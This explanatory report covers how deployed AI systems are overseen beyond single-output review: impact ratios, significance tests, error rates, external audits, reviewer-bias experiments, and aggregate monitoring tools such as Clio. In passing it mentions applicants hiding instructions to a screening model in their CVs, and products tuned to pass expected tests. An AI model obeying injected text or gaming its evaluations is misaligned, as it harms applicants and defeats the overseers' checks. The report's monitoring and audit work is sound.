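# Overseeing deployed AI beyond human review of single outputs: aggregate analysis, demographic breakdowns, stated objectives and external audit

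## Checking single outputs and checking the whole system

Overseeing a deployed AI system means checking whether it does what it should and stepping in when it does not. Many organisations do this through per-item review, in which a person checks outputs one at a time and can accept, change or reject each one. For example, a bank officer reads each loan refusal before it goes out, or a radiologist looks at each scan the software has marked.

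Reviewing outputs one at a time can catch failures that are visible in a single output. Other failures appear only across many outputs, in differences between groups of people, or in what the developers set the system to predict. Finding these requires checking counts, records and design documents. Some of these checks predate modern AI. US employers have compared the hiring rates of different groups under federal guidelines since 1978, and much of the vocabulary comes from that practice.

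### A recruiter and a screening tool

Suppose a company advertises one job and receives 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. A screening tool gives each application a score between 0 and 1. It labels applications that score above 0.5 "recommend" and those that score lower "do not recommend", and adds a sentence or two of explanation. A recruiter then reads an applicant's CV alongside the label and explanation, and decides whether to accept the label.

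Real products work in much this way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at pymetrics, a vendor whose software assesses applicants using short online games instead of a CV. A model scores the game results, a cutoff of 0.5 turns the score into a recommendation, and the employer decides whom to interview. Some clients prefer finer grades to a yes or no.

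The recruiter can catch many mistakes. The tool may have missed a licence that the applicant mentions on page two, or its explanation may include a degree the applicant doesn't have. The recruiter also knows things that weren't in the tool's input, such as that the team has just lost its only Portuguese speaker.

How much of this happens depends on which outputs the recruiter reads. Reading 1,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, so a busy recruiter may read only the recommended ones, and then nobody reviews the wrongful rejections. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because a hiring manager with so many applicants is unlikely to look further at the people the tool has screened out.

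Even a recruiter who carefully reads all 1,000 applications can miss a bias in the tool's decisions. Reading them all would be enough to remove the tool's errors if every application had one right answer and the recruiter knew it, but screening usually includes many close calls where a sensible person could defend either decision. The bias can lie entirely in how the tool decides those cases. The recruiter may be right each time to accept a borderline woman's rejection as reasonable, and the tool may still be rejecting borderline women while letting borderline men through.

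Four further checks cover what the recruiter cannot see from one application:

- Aggregate output analysis measures patterns over many of the tool's outputs, and the employer uses it to ask what the tool does habitually, such as giving the same stock reason for hundreds of different rejections.
- A demographic breakdown reports the results separately for each group of people, such as by sex, race or age, and so addresses whether the tool works differently for some of them.
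- Disclosure of the objective function, the quantity that the developers trained or set the tool to maximise or predict, lets others ask whether that quantity is what the employer wants, since a tool that predicts resemblance to current staff is not predicting good work.
- An external audit is an assessment against stated criteria by people who neither built nor operate the tool, and it addresses whether the organisation's own account of the tool holds up.

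### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, which here is a recommendation. If the tool recommends 300 of the 600 men and 140 of the 400 women, the selection rate is 50% for men and 35% for women.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. For men, who have the highest rate, it is 1.

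The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a difference in selection rates large enough and statistically firm enough to warrant scrutiny. The tool's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, adopted the rule with other federal agencies in guidelines from 1978. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the same requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

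The rule is looser in the legal text than the pass mark people often take it for. Under the codified guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. Where the numbers are too small to rely on, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar use elsewhere. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability. An employer can still justify a procedure that has adverse impact, mainly by validating it, which means showing with evidence that it measures or predicts something important to the job.

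The guidelines also start from the whole hiring process, whose results can hide a disparity in the tool's recommendations. Suppose the recruiter, working from those recommendations, invites 60 men and 38 women to interview. The selection rates are 10% and 9.5%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.95. Under what the EEOC calls the "bottom line", federal agencies would not usually go on to examine the separate parts of a process with that result. But the tool's own ratio is still 0.70. The recruiter has been offsetting the tool's disparity, perhaps without knowing it, and a successor might not. An employer that wants to know about the tool therefore has to compare selection rates at the tool's stage as well as at the end.

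The rule lost much of its official standing in the US in 2026. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for unequal results regardless of its intent. In June the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional and pressured employers into racial discrimination. On 8 December the EEOC rescinded its hiring and promotion guidelines, according to *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), an Associated Press story run by the radio station WGAU. TrustList's human-resources news page *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* lists the four-fifths rule among the rescinded standards.

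National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that the June opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, or end private or state-law claims. The EEOC's summary of its plan, which the National Law Review quoted before the vote, said the rescission would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. New York City's audit rules for hiring tools use the same impact ratio. The 0.8 threshold remains a common reference point, but it has much less federal authority than it did a year ago.

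### Telling a real gap from luck

An impact ratio takes no account of how many people it rests on. If the tool had handled only 50 applications and recommended 15 of 30 men and 7 of 20 women, the rates would again be 50% and 35% and the ratio again 0.70. Two more women recommended would have lifted it to 0.90. Analysts therefore add a test of whether chance could plausibly have produced the gap. The usual one is the two-sample z-test:

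$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the pooled rate, which is the selection rate of both groups combined. The numerator is the gap between the selection rates, and the denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce if both groups were equally likely to be recommended. So $z$ is the observed gap measured in standard errors.

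For the 1,000 applications, the pooled rate is 440 / 1,000 = 0.44 and the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, so the 15-point gap gives a z of about 4.7. With 50 applications, the standard error is 14.3 points, and the same gap gives a z of only about 1.05.

The conventional threshold for z is 1.96. If men and women had the same chance of a recommendation, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. A z outside this range therefore means that luck is a poor explanation for the gap. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the tool discriminates, and it does not identify the cause, which could be the tool, the advertisement or the mix of people who applied. The sign of z depends only on which group comes first in the formula, so only its size matters.

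Bommasani and colleagues turn the EEOC standard into two conditions that must both hold: an impact ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. Either condition can hold without the other, as a third case with 10,000 applications illustrates.

| Applications | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 of 600 | 140 of 400 | 0.70 | 4.68 |
| 50 | 15 of 30 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
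| 10,000 | 3,000 of 6,000 | 1,800 of 4,000 | 0.90 | 4.90 |

Only the first row meets both conditions. In the last row, chance is an even less plausible explanation for the gap than in the first, but the ratio is well above 0.8. Even so, 200 more women would have been recommended if their rate had matched the men's. People have to judge whether that difference is "practical", because the formula doesn't settle it.

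### Error rates

Selection rates measure how many applicants the tool selects from each group, not whether it selects the right ones. To check that, an analyst needs to know which applicants were suitable. Suppose a panel of experienced managers assesses all 1,000 applications without seeing the tool's output and finds half of each group suitable. Comparing their verdicts with the tool's labels gives four counts for each group.

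| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, recommended | 240 | 120 |
| Suitable, not recommended (false negatives) | 60 | 80 |
| Unsuitable, recommended (false positives) | 60 | 20 |
| Unsuitable, not recommended | 240 | 180 |

The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the tool fails to recommend. It is 20% for men (60 of 300) and 40% for women (80 of 200). The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the tool recommends. It is 20% for men (60 of 300) and 10% for women (20 of 200). The tool is therefore twice as likely to fail to recommend a suitable woman as a suitable man, and twice as likely to recommend an unsuitable man as an unsuitable woman. Overall accuracy shows little of this difference, because it is 80% for men and 75% for women.

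The same selection rates could also have arisen in another way. If the panel had found only 100 of the 400 women suitable, and the tool had made mistakes at the same 20% rates for women as for men, it would have recommended 80 of the 100 suitable women and 60 of the 300 unsuitable ones, again 140 in total. The impact ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would come from who applied, or from how the panel defined "suitable", rather than from the tool making more mistakes about women. Selection rates alone cannot distinguish between the two situations.

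"Positive" here means only that the tool assigns the label it is built to detect. That label is good news for a job applicant but bad news for someone flagged by a tool that predicts crime or fraud, so the false positives of such a tool are the people it wrongly harms.

Error rates are harder to get than selection rates because someone has to supply the right answers. An employer can see how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so without something like the panel it has no direct way to count its false negatives.

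### Who does the checking, and when

An internal check is run by the people who built or operate the tool. Counting the 300 men and 140 women is an internal check whether the company's own analysts or the vendor does it. An outside firm does an external audit when it receives the tool's records and reports on them against criteria set in advance. A university team that submits invented applications and compares the results against such criteria is also doing an external audit, though it sees much less than the firm does.

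Parties with more access to an AI system tend to be less independent of the company that runs it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access each party typically has. Internal teams have white-box access, meaning they can see the model's internals and the data behind it. Third-party auditors usually get part of that access, under controlled conditions, and regulators get part or all of it. Outside researchers and ordinary users mostly have black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the outputs. The company's analysts are therefore best placed to find the cause of the gap between men and women. But they work for the organisation that would have to pay for fixing it, and they may be free to choose the measure or leave the result unreported. An outsider who sees only the outputs may be able to establish that the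 gap exists, but not why.

Insiders and outsiders can each check a tool before its release or during live use. Before release, the vendor can run the tool on old applications that experts have already judged, and can hold it back if the results are poor. Once the tool is live, the employer counts what happens to actual applicants. By then some people have already lost out, and the right answers are often late or missing. Vadlamani and colleagues also point out that corrections are needed too quickly to fully retrain the model.

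A good result before release may not hold afterwards, because the mix of applicants changes, people learn what the tool rewards and rewrite their CVs to suit, and employers start using it for jobs the vendor did not anticipate. Developers can also tune a product to a test they expect; Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which cars ran cleaner in tests than on the road. Even without such tuning, the screening tool's impact ratio could be 0.92 on last year's applications and 0.70 on this year's.

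## What reviewers of single outputs catch and miss

A recruiter who uses a screening tool every day may not notice when it starts treating women worse than men. One person's caseload is usually too small to show the gap, however carefully they read. Seeing a recommendation also changes how people judge a case, often without their knowing.

### One reviewer's caseload

Suppose a bank's AI system approves 50% of loan applicants from one group and 38% from another, an impact ratio of 0.76. A reviewer who handles 20 cases from each group will see, on average, ten approvals in the first group and seven or eight in the second. Putting those rates into the z-test gives:

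$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.38}{\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.56 \times \left(\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20}\right)}} \approx \frac{0.12}{0.157} \approx 0.76$$

The test statistic matches the impact ratio only by coincidence, and it is far below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. If the system treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in ten. If the true rates were 50% and 38%, the disadvantaged group would do as well as the other group or better in roughly one caseload in four.

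With 2,000 cases from each group, the same two rates give a z of about 7.6, which for practical purposes rules out chance. Increasing the number of cases a hundredfold makes z ten times as large, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

Forty cases don't contain enough information to reveal the gap, even to a reviewer who reads every file closely, remembers all of them and has no prejudices. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help by itself. A hundred reviewers with 40 cases each would cover all 4,000 files, but each would still be looking at a z of around 0.76. The gap becomes visible only when somebody pools the records and counts. One reviewer might get through 4,000 files over several years, but would still need to have kept a tally by group, which isn't part of judging files one at a time.

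An extreme gap, however, might well make an attentive reviewer suspicious. For example, if the system approved 18 of 20 applicants from one group and 6 of 20 from the other, z would be about 3.9.

### How professionals used AI advice

The calculation assumes that the tool does not affect the reviewer's judgement. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, used an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test how people behave in practice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

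To get real outcomes to predict, the researchers first had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, then play a game in which each person received a small loan, saw it triple and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

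Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. The HR professionals were hiring for the adding task and the bankers were lending in the game, and both earned more if the people they picked did well. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair AI, and 477 saw grades from the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

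The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, shows how much their limited use of the advice worsened the results.

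| Task | AI advice | Average result of applicants the professionals chose | Average result of applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (points repaid) | None | 109.1 | – |
| Lending (points repaid) | Fair | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending (points repaid) | Generic | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring (sums completed) | None | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring (sums completed) | Fair | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring (sums completed) | Generic | 59.9 | 64.8 |

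Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and access to the AI didn't improve their results. The researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and kept no separate test set, so the AI would probably do somewhat worse on new applicants.

Ignoring most of the advice did not stop the discrimination. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI moved their choices towards men and further towards Germans. Both write-ups describe the shift towards men, but they differ on its extent. In the 2024 paper, the researchers say the preference for women turned into discrimination against women. In the detailed results of the 2025 report, they describe a weaker preference for women overall, which became a preference for men among male professionals.

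The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German professionals were still biased against Italian applicants. So the reviewers let some of the generic AI's bias through and overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicant they already preferred.

The Commission's own summaries seem to disagree about whether the professionals followed the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow a fair AI as an unfair one. The 55% figure is consistent with both, because the earlier summary describes how much people followed the advice and the later one compares the two AIs. A small influence can still matter if it is always in the same direction. Each professional made only 12 choices, too few for anyone to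 notice a shift of a few percentage points in their own decisions.

They also had little insight into what they were doing. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. The generic AI was rated as fair as the fair one, even though the researchers had told the people who saw it that it used gender and nationality. An organisation that surveys its reviewers to find out whether oversight is working may therefore learn very little.

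### When people follow a biased recommendation

Other people have followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each set had four equally qualified men and a fifth candidate who lacked the qualifications. Two of the four were white, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled race. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

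The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias. Each participant worked once without recommendations and once each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. In the severe condition, every recommended candidate came from one racial group. For some participants, the moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in real language models. For example, in the comparison of white and Black candidates for well-paid jobs, about 84% of the recommendations favoured white candidates. Other participants saw the same bias in reverse.

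Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations were biased, they chose candidates from whichever group the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

As with the recruiter's close calls, a reviewer can't detect the bias from a single shortlist. Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates must take two from one group and one from the other, so the bias shows only when the same group gets two places more often over many rounds.

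The 55% and 90% figures need careful comparison because the two experiments measured different things. The Joint Research Centre paid professionals for good picks and gave them applicants who differed in income, education and other ways. According to University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the American participants came from the online survey platform Prolific, and their qualified candidates were equally good by design. Following the AI is a reasonable way to break a tie, so I would not take 90% as an estimate for experienced recruiters with varied applicants, but it may be a fair guide to how people choose between closely matched candidates.

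Automation bias is excessive deference to a machine, and algorithm aversion is unwarranted rejection of its advice. The same people can show signs of both. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, yet also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A low rate of agreement with the AI is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are checking its work carefully.

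### Correcting a visible error

Both hiring experiments involved choices with no clearly marked right answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers in which the right answer was about as obvious as it could be. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The fair score was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the score and others that an AI system had, then asked all of them for their own score.

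When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair score on average. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points to the remaining error, making it 22% larger. When the proposed score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

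The researchers suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent. They treat this explanation as tentative because they asked teachers for their impressions only after the teachers had seen the score. If the pattern carries over to hiring or lending, reviewers would be slower to correct the AI when it wrongly scores someone too low.

The label had a small effect compared with the error that remained whoever had proposed the score. The proposed score was three points off, and teachers still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average, even with the marked answers in front of them. Some of this may have been deliberate, because not all teachers think a grade should just count correct answers. But it suggests that a proposed score strongly influences reviewers even when they can easily work out the right one. Real grading has less obvious answers and more time pressure, which could make people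 defer to proposed scores either more or less.

### Green's argument about false security

Many laws and policies nevertheless rely on human reviewers as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, which is close to per-item review. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the algorithm. Seven require human input to be "meaningful".

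Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on each one. Officials in courts and child welfare usually have discretion already, and the evidence on how they use it is mostly discouraging. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

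The policies don't define "meaningful" oversight, and the measures they suggest have a poor record. For example, explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. Training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Part of the difficulty is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge which of its predictions are wrong.

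Green's larger complaint is that a nominal safeguard makes it easier to adopt a bad system and harder to hold anyone senior responsible for it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the system's users. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to deploy it.

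A Wisconsin case shows the same problem in legal reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to show them to judges if they may not change any.

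Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which puts the burden on the agency before it adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify its plan in writing:

- It would show that the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition.
- It would show that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend heavily on individual discretion. Where discretion matters a lot and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
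- If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would provide experimental evidence that they can do the job, ideally from tests with lay people first and then with practitioners. It would also monitor them after launch, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

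The later experiments support Green's central claim, that the presence of a reviewer is not evidence of protection. I think the case for testing reviewers before relying on them is very strong. But the experiments are much weaker evidence on whether reviewers are worth having. The Joint Research Centre team deliberately limited its models to information that the professionals also saw. The Washington participants had short, tidy CVs, and the Greek teachers had a list of marked answers. None of these reviewers could use the main advantages of a human reviewer, such as being able to telephone the applicant, ask for a missing document or draw on something the system had never received.

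### What reviewers still do

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions made no difference on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This supports keeping human judgement but casts doubt on the common arrangement in which the reviewer sees the AI's answer first.

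There is also some evidence that reviewers correct errors in real use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Child-welfare staff see this prediction when they decide which reports to investigate. Green cites a 2020 evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The evaluation covers one tool in one county, and Green contrasts it with evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. Still, it counts against any claim that reviewers just accept a tool's mistakes without question.

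Part of a reviewer's work is considering a person's circumstances, which has little to do with predicting better than the algorithm. When Goulas and colleagues invited the teachers to comment, most of those with reservations about AI grading were worried about things like illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One asked how to grade a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. Teachers may disagree about whether such facts should affect a grade, but someone has to know them to decide, and a system that receives only the exercise can't take them into account.

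Reviewers can also correct a wrong decision for the person it affected. In the loan example, 2,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group would have received 240 more approvals if the system had approved them at the other group's rate. The z of 7.6 means that luck doesn't explain the shortfall, but it doesn't identify 240 people or show that any particular refusal was wrong. An applicant refused because of someone else's debt needs a person with the authority to look at the file, accept the evidence and change the result, whether or not the two groups' approval rates differ.

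Green correctly points out that a right to request human review puts the burden on people the system has already harmed, many of whom won't know the right exists or have the means to use it. This is a good reason not to rely on complaints to find a system's faults, but a much weaker reason to deny review to people who do complain.

Organisations can also improve reviewers' performance, within limits. Green notes that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the combined result. Wilson and colleagues found that taking a test of unconscious racial associations before screening could increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. Warnings may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants warned about AI errors said afterwards that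 they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Participants who accepted the AI's biased advice most freely also tended to rate it as the most helpful.

Other common measures still need testing. Allegheny County, for instance, has required staff to give a written justification and get a supervisor's approval when they override the tool. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it, which could discourage the corrections reviewers are there to make.

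## Finding patterns across many outputs

The loan disparity that no reviewer could see in 40 cases becomes obvious when someone counts approvals across all 4,000. Aggregate output analysis applies the same idea to everything a deployed system produces. Approvals are easy to count because each decision is already a yes or a no. Written outputs, such as a screening tool's explanations or a chatbot's answers, take more work because someone first has to decide what to look for and label each output.

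### What to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an organisation might monitor into six categories. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from federal agencies. The examples in the last column apply the categories to a screening tool.

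| Category | Question | What an employer might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether recommendations still match the verdicts of experienced managers |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Whether some applications never receive a score |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and high in quality? | Whether recruiters understand the explanations |
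| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether applicants hide instructions to the model in their CVs |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether it meets local audit requirements |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether every employer using the tool rejects the same people |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and none is specifically about differences between groups. A tool that works well for men and badly for women has a functionality problem, probably a compliance problem and possibly a large-scale one. An employer that checks only the overall figure in each category could miss this difference.

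The report mostly lists unsolved problems. Workshop participants complained that monitoring had no agreed standards, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

### From logs to findings

Suppose a company's screening tool handles 50,000 applications in a year, and someone suspects that it marks people down for career breaks.

The company first needs to log the tool's score, label and explanation for each application, along with the date, the job and the tool's version. If it stores only the recruiter's final decision, it can't separate the tool's behaviour from the recruiter's corrections. The records of one output may also be split across systems belonging to the employer, the vendor and a cloud provider. Rao and colleagues list this kind of fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring.

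Labelling 50,000 explanations by hand would take too long, so the company draws a sample. The sample should be random, because a sample of complaints would overstate the problem and a sample of the applications recruiters opened would leave out most of the rejections. If 4% of all explanations count a career break against the applicant, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between about 2.8% and 5.2%. But a fault that affects one output in 10,000 has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in that sample, even though it would affect about five applicants a year.

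Next, a person or an AI judge (a language model that labels or grades outputs) answers the same question about every output in the sample. A specific question such as "Does this explanation count a gap in employment against the applicant?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is this explanation unfair?", which different people will answer differently. It helps to try the questions on other data first. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, first tested questions on 10,000 conversations from the public dataset WildChat to see whether the answers distinguished meaningfully between conversations.

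The company can then group the outputs by something it already knows, such as the job or the version of the tool. Or it can use clustering software, which groups similar texts, to find patterns nobody thought to look for. The usual algorithm, k-means, produces as many clusters as the analyst asks for, whether or not the texts naturally form that many groups. It may split one pattern between several clusters, which makes the pattern look smaller than it is, or put an unusual output into a cluster it hardly resembles.

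The rate in each group is easy to calculate, but comparing many groups produces false alarms. With 66 comparisons and the usual 1-in-20 significance threshold, about three will look significant even if there are no real differences. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it to 1 in 1,320. Rechecking the same figure every month creates a similar problem.

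Someone then has to read some of the outputs behind any unusual figure. A high rate may mean that the tool penalises career breaks, but it may also mean that one client asked for unbroken experience or that the judge misread "no gaps in employment". This is still review of single outputs, but the aggregate figures help reviewers choose which ones to read.

### Clio: clustering conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that automates most of this work for conversations with Claude. Anthropic built it because users send millions of messages a day, far more than its staff could read, and many contain private information. Clio works in six stages:

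1. A small language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Clio also records simple attributes, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and k-means groups the summaries.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
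4. A larger model sees a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks each description and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
6. Clio arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics to thousands of narrow ones, which analysts can browse on a map.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. In a sample of one million conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%.

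To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 categories. On a similar set about harmful topics, it sorted 84% correctly, which the researchers attributed partly to Claude's reluctance to write realistic examples. People also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations covering several topics tended to omit some requests and focus on the most harmful ones. Real conversations are probably messier than the ones Claude wrote for the test, so I expect Clio to sort fewer than 94% of them correctly.

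Clio's use in safety work is the best evidence that it finds things that reviewing conversations one at a time cannot. In one case, it grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer would have been right to pass each one. Investigators found that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

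The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. They had Claude rate how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, then looked for clusters where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for CV advice and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, although they matched human ratings only fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.84. A disagreement alone therefore doesn't show which model was wrong, but it is a reason to read the conversations.

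Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove a pattern is absent. It also covers only what people say to Claude, not what they do afterwards.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let three external institutions design studies that used the system to analyse Claude's usage data. Stanford and Oxford each analysed about 250,000 conversations from the Claude website, and the AI evaluation group METR analysed about 250,000 from Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic reviewed the study designs, ran the analyses itself and excluded all business customers, including those that build Claude into their own products. An employer's screening tool built on Claude would therefore not have appeared in the data.

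### Changing only the user's name

Clio looks for patterns without a particular hypothesis. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested the hypothesis that OpenAI's ChatGPT gives people different answers depending on their names. First-person fairness is fairness to the person using the chatbot, as opposed to someone it is assessing, such as a job applicant. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, for example because its memory feature had stored it.

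The researchers took the first message from real chats and generated new answers to it, changing only the user's name. They used names common among women or men and among Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. They used only first messages because a different answer would have changed what the user said next. They sorted about 11.4 million messages by task and found that 30% fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a CV or a story. The final set had about 1.1 million messages, and the study covered six models.

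A single pair of answers proves very little, because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT chooses between the two at random, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get the education projects and the man the engineering ones, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

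$$H = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

If names make no difference, $H$ is zero on average. A positive $H$ means that the stereotyped pairing is more common than its reverse.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged the answers. In early trials the researchers told it which group had received each answer, and it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often contradicted itself by labeling the same pair harmful again. They solved much of this by hiding the groups, so the judge had to match each answer to the group that would stereotypically receive it. They also showed it every pair in both orders.

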